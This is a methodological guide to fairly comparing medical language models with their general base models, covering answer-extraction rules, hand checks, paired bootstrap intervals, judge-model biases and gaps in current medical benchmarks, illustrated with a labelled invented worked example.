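The evaluator should save every response and score it twice, once with strict and once with lenient extraction. Strict extraction gives the usable score, and lenient extraction estimates the knowledge score. The second scoring takes minutes because it reuses the saved responses. The evaluator should fix both sets of rules before anyone sees the results and must apply them to every model.

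In early experiments for Medmarks, correct answers lost marks because of their format. This happened more often with smaller models and medically fine-tuned ones, although even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Warner and colleagues therefore wrote a program that accepts the option's letter, its exact text or both. It removes leftover reasoning, ignores capitalisation and punctuation, and tries to recognise when a response mentions an option only to reject it.

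For each model and each set of rules, the evaluator should publish the share of responses that the scoring program couldn't parse, along with the resulting lower and upper bounds on accuracy. This takes no extra work because the program already has the counts. If the two models' ranges overlap, the test can't show which has more medical knowledge until someone checks the unparsed responses.

Someone should then check a random sample of the extractions by hand, without knowing which model wrote each response. The sample should include answers that the strict rule accepted, since a program can misread even a tidy response. If the checker finds no errors in 100 responses, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Finding none in 300 lowers that limit to about 1%. At half a minute per response, checking 300 from each of two models takes about five hours.

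### Tests to run alongside

An instruction-following test shows whether a model's formatting problem on a medical exam is part of a wider loss of the ability to follow instructions. IFEval is easy to run because a program marks the answers, but it has only 541 prompts, so it can detect only a large loss.

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a medical alternative to IFEval, with 400 conversations averaging 22 rounds. In some, the user describes several patients and then asks how "he" should be treated. In others, the instructions limit the model to medicine, but the user asks for fun games. The best of 17 models passed 59.75% of the cases, but the researchers had deliberately kept questions that several models failed. The test costs more to run than IFEval because the conversations are long and a judge model has to mark them.

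Such a test doesn't explain an exam score on its own. In *MedGUIDE*, the test of cancer-treatment guidelines, Li and colleagues also gave their 25 models IFEval and a test of medical knowledge. The MedGUIDE ranking correlated at 0.71 with the IFEval ranking and at 0.85 with the medical knowledge ranking. The researchers take this as a sign that both abilities contribute. But strong models tend to do well on everything, so the correlations would probably be high even if instruction following had no effect on MedGUIDE scores. Comparing each medical model with its starting model would give better evidence.

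When a judge model marks open-ended answers, the evaluator also has to control for length. The simplest way is to publish each model's average answer length and a length-adjusted score beside the raw one. When the judge compares pairs of answers, the evaluator can fit a straight line to the judge's preference against the logarithm of the answers' length ratio. The line's value at a log ratio of zero estimates the preference between answers of equal length. Both calculations are quick, but the second is unreliable when few pairs are similar in length. Apertus-8B's answers on HealthBench averaged 1,644 characters before medical training and 5,023 after it, so an equal-length estimate from such answers would be mostly guesswork.

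The order of the two answers also matters. For *MEDIC*, Kanithi and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. This doubles the number of judge calls.

### The paired bootstrap

A difference between two scores may depend on which questions happened to be in the test. The paired bootstrap estimates how much the difference would vary with other questions of the same kind. For a test of 1,000 questions, a program does the following:

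1. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the test, returning each one before the next draw, so some questions appear several times and others not at all.
2. It scores both models on this same draw and subtracts the general model's score from the medical model's.
3. It repeats the first two steps 10,000 times and sorts the differences.
4. It discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

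If the whole interval is above zero, the medical model's lead is statistically significant. If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is better. The program works from saved marks, so even 10,000 repetitions take seconds.

Both models must be scored on the same draw of questions because they tend to do badly on the same ones. A draw with many hard questions lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Separate draws for each model would leave that effect in the difference and make the interval around it too wide.

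A short formula gives nearly the same answer. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the medical model gets right, and c the number that only the general model gets right. Each question adds 1, −1 or 0 to the medical model's lead, so

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n.

The 95% interval is roughly the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect the uncertainty only through n, the total number of questions.

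When several marks belong to the same case, the program should draw whole cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, for example, drew whole conversations from HealthBench, where each answer is marked against several criteria.

The interval accounts only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs or the choice of scoring rule, which can matter more. For the same OLMo-2 responses, the interval for the average gain on the medical exams was 3.8 to 6.1 points under strict marking and 0.6 to 2.6 under lenient marking.

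Running many comparisons also makes false positives likely, because about one test in twenty will show a significant difference by chance even when two models are equally good. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for this and note that a correction would have reduced their number of significant results. An evaluator who tests a pair of models on twenty question sets should therefore not base a claim on a single win.

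### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator compares a medical model with the instruction-tuned general model it was fine-tuned from. Both models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options. Each model uses its own chat template and a prompt chosen for it on 500 other questions. Both prompts tell the model to end with the word "Answer" and a letter. All the figures below are invented.

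| | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the strict rule can read | 985 | 880 |
| Correct under the strict rule | 690 | 655 |
| Further responses the lenient rules can read | 10 | 98 |
| Correct among those, after a check by hand | 6 | 71 |
| Total correct under lenient scoring | 696 | 726 |
| Still unreadable | 5 | 22 |

Under the strict rule, the general model scores 69.0% and the medical model 65.5%. But the rule fails to extract an answer from 12.0% of the medical model's responses, compared with 1.5% of the general model's, and counts those responses as wrong. The medical model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 65.5% to 77.5%, and the general model's from 69.0% to 70.5%. These ranges overlap, so the strict scores don't show which model answers more questions correctly.

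Lenient scoring at first gives the medical model 75 more correct answers. A person reads all 108 newly readable responses and finds four in which the medical model named the correct option but rejected it, reducing the gain to 71. The same person checks 300 responses from each model that the strict rule had accepted and finds no errors. Under lenient scoring, the medical model now scores higher than the general model, 72.6% to 69.6%.

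For the intervals, the evaluator needs to know how the two models did on the same questions.

| Scoring | Both right | Only medical right | Only general right | Both wrong | Medical minus general (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 555 | 100 | 135 | 210 | −3.5 | −6.5 to −0.5 |
| Lenient | 621 | 105 | 75 | 199 | +3.0 | +0.4 to +5.6 |

In the lenient row, b is 105 and c is 75, so the standard error is √(180 − 0.9) / 1,000, or 1.34 points. The ranking reverses between the two rows, and both results are statistically significant. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the lenient interval to between −1.0 and +7.0, which would have suggested that the medical model's lead could have been noise.

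That leaves 27 responses, five from the general model and 22 from the medical model, in which even a person can't find a clear choice. In the worst case for the medical model, all five would count as correct and all 22 as wrong. Its lead would then shrink to 2.5 points, with an interval of about −0.1 to +5.1. The evidence that the medical model has more knowledge is therefore fairly good but not conclusive.

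The evaluator could defend this statement: "On these 1,000 questions, the medical model chose the correct option more often than its starting model when we accepted any clear answer (72.6% against 69.6%; 95% interval for the difference, 0.4 to 5.6 points). It gave a correct answer in the requested form less often (65.5% against 69.0%; 95% interval for the difference, −6.5 to −0.5 points)." The evaluator should report the unparsed shares and the worst case next to it. The evaluator could not conclude from the strict score alone that medical training had made the model worse at medicine, or from the lenient score that it was the better model for a hospital.

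### How each control can fail

Lenient rules can extract a letter from a rambling response even when the model never chose one. If the 98 extra answers in the example had been random letters, about 25 would have been correct, adding an undeserved 2.5 points to the medical model's score. In fact 71 (72%) were correct, close to the model's 74% on the responses that the strict rule could parse. This comparison is a useful check on any lenient score. If the extra answers are correct about as often as chance, the rules are probably extracting letters that the model didn't choose.

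Comparing two models with a single judge model can be misleading, because different judges can favor different models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had three judge models compare EuroLLM-9B's answers to clinical cases before and after medical training. Counting ties as half a win, the medical version won 34.2% of cases with one judge, 50.5% with another and 70.7% with the third. In a separate check of 60 training examples, a clinician found six factual errors, and each of two judge models detected only three of them.

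Detailed marking instructions greatly improved six judge models' agreement with human markers on MedMT-Bench, from 38–41% without specific points to check to 85–92% with them. Even the best judge could not reliably separate models with similar scores. Human markers scored Claude 4 Sonnet slightly above Claude 4 Opus (53.5% to 53.0%), but the judge scored Opus higher (54.0% to 52.25%).

Forcing a model to output only an answer letter prevents it from reasoning in writing, which can favour either the medical model or the general one. With no examples in the prompt, Meditron-70B beat the general model it was built from on none of the medical knowledge sets when it wrote freely, and on 30.8% when it could output only letters. Jeong and colleagues found that some other medical models, including Clinical Camel, did worse with letters only. One compromise is to let the model write its full response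 and then force it to choose a letter. This needs a second call to the model, and the letter is a guess if the reasoning never reached a conclusion.

Worked examples in a prompt show a model how to do the task as well as how to format the answer, so a higher score with them doesn't prove that format was the problem. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could also test the medical model with geography examples that use the same layout and the same kind of final answer. If these raised its score as much as medical examples did, format would be the more likely explanation. This would take two extra runs, one with the geography examples and one with no examples.

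### Reporting two numbers

Every comparison should report both the knowledge score and the usable score, whichever is the main result. In the worked comparison, the medical model has a knowledge score of 72.6% and a usable score of 65.5%, while the general model has 69.6% and 69.0%.

A claim that medical training improved a model's medical knowledge should be based on comparing its knowledge score with the starting model's. The paper should also report the usable score, because the training may have done harm that the knowledge score is designed not to measure.

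A hospital should normally base a purchase on the usable score, but only if the test used the hospital's own format. It should therefore replace the exam format with the record or code list that its software will receive. It should also test the models with any safeguards it plans to use, such as constrained decoding or a program that sends faulty records back for correction.

The knowledge score can still matter to a buyer when the two scores are far apart. In the example, a correction step could recover at most 71 correct answers from the medical model and 6 from the general model, not counting the few that even a person can't read. If it recovered most of them, the medical model would become the better choice, though the correction step would require extra model calls.

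If clinicians will read the model's answers themselves, a missing option letter hardly matters. The hospital should rely more on graded answers to questions like its own, with answer length controlled. It should count a response as a failure if it ignores an instruction the clinicians need the model to follow.

### What current benchmarks and guidelines require

None of the four recent medical benchmarks below follows the whole procedure, but each already includes part of it.

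| Benchmark | What it already includes | What an evaluator would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | IFEval and mathematics tests beside the medical ones; both answer orders in judged comparisons | Prompts chosen for each model, since every model ran under uniform settings |
| MedGUIDE | IFEval and a medical knowledge test on the same models | The starting models of its medical models |
| Medmarks | Lenient marking, shuffled options, and general counterparts for its medical models | Prompts chosen for each model |
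| MedMT-Bench | Instruction following in long medical conversations | A separate test of medical knowledge |

Medmarks comes closest to a fair test of knowledge, and its results are better for medical models than those of most older studies. It ranks models by weighted average win rate across its benchmarks. MedGemma-27B scored 0.502, against 0.461 for Gemma-3-27B, and MedGemma-4B scored 0.378, against 0.321 for Gemma-3-4B. Lenient marking may partly explain why medical models did better than in older studies, but Warner and colleagues also tested only recent ones. Some of their other comparisons are weaker. Baichuan-M2 beat the general model it was built from, but only Baichuan-M2 was trained in written reasoning. For AntAngelMed, another medical model, the paper's text reports a lead of 0.035 over its starting model, but a table in the same paper puts them only 0.002 apart.

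In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) applied MedCheck, a 46-question checklist for judging benchmarks, to 56 medical benchmarks. Three of the questions are relevant to fair comparison: whether the benchmark gives baseline results for other models or for people, tests robustness to changes in the input, and uses statistical tests. Fifty of the 56 benchmarks did not test robustness. None of the questions mentions answer extraction, output format or the starting model, so a benchmark could probably satisfy the checklist while counting every badly formatted answer as a medical error.

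The main guide for published studies is *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025). It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every type of study. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, lists it for studies that develop, tune, prompt or evaluate a language model. TRIPOD-LLM covers what researchers disclose, so a study could report an unfair comparison in full and still comply. Disclosure would at least let readers see whether both models had suitable prompts. But *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies in kidney medicine, applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and found that researchers often left out details of how they had set up and prompted their models.
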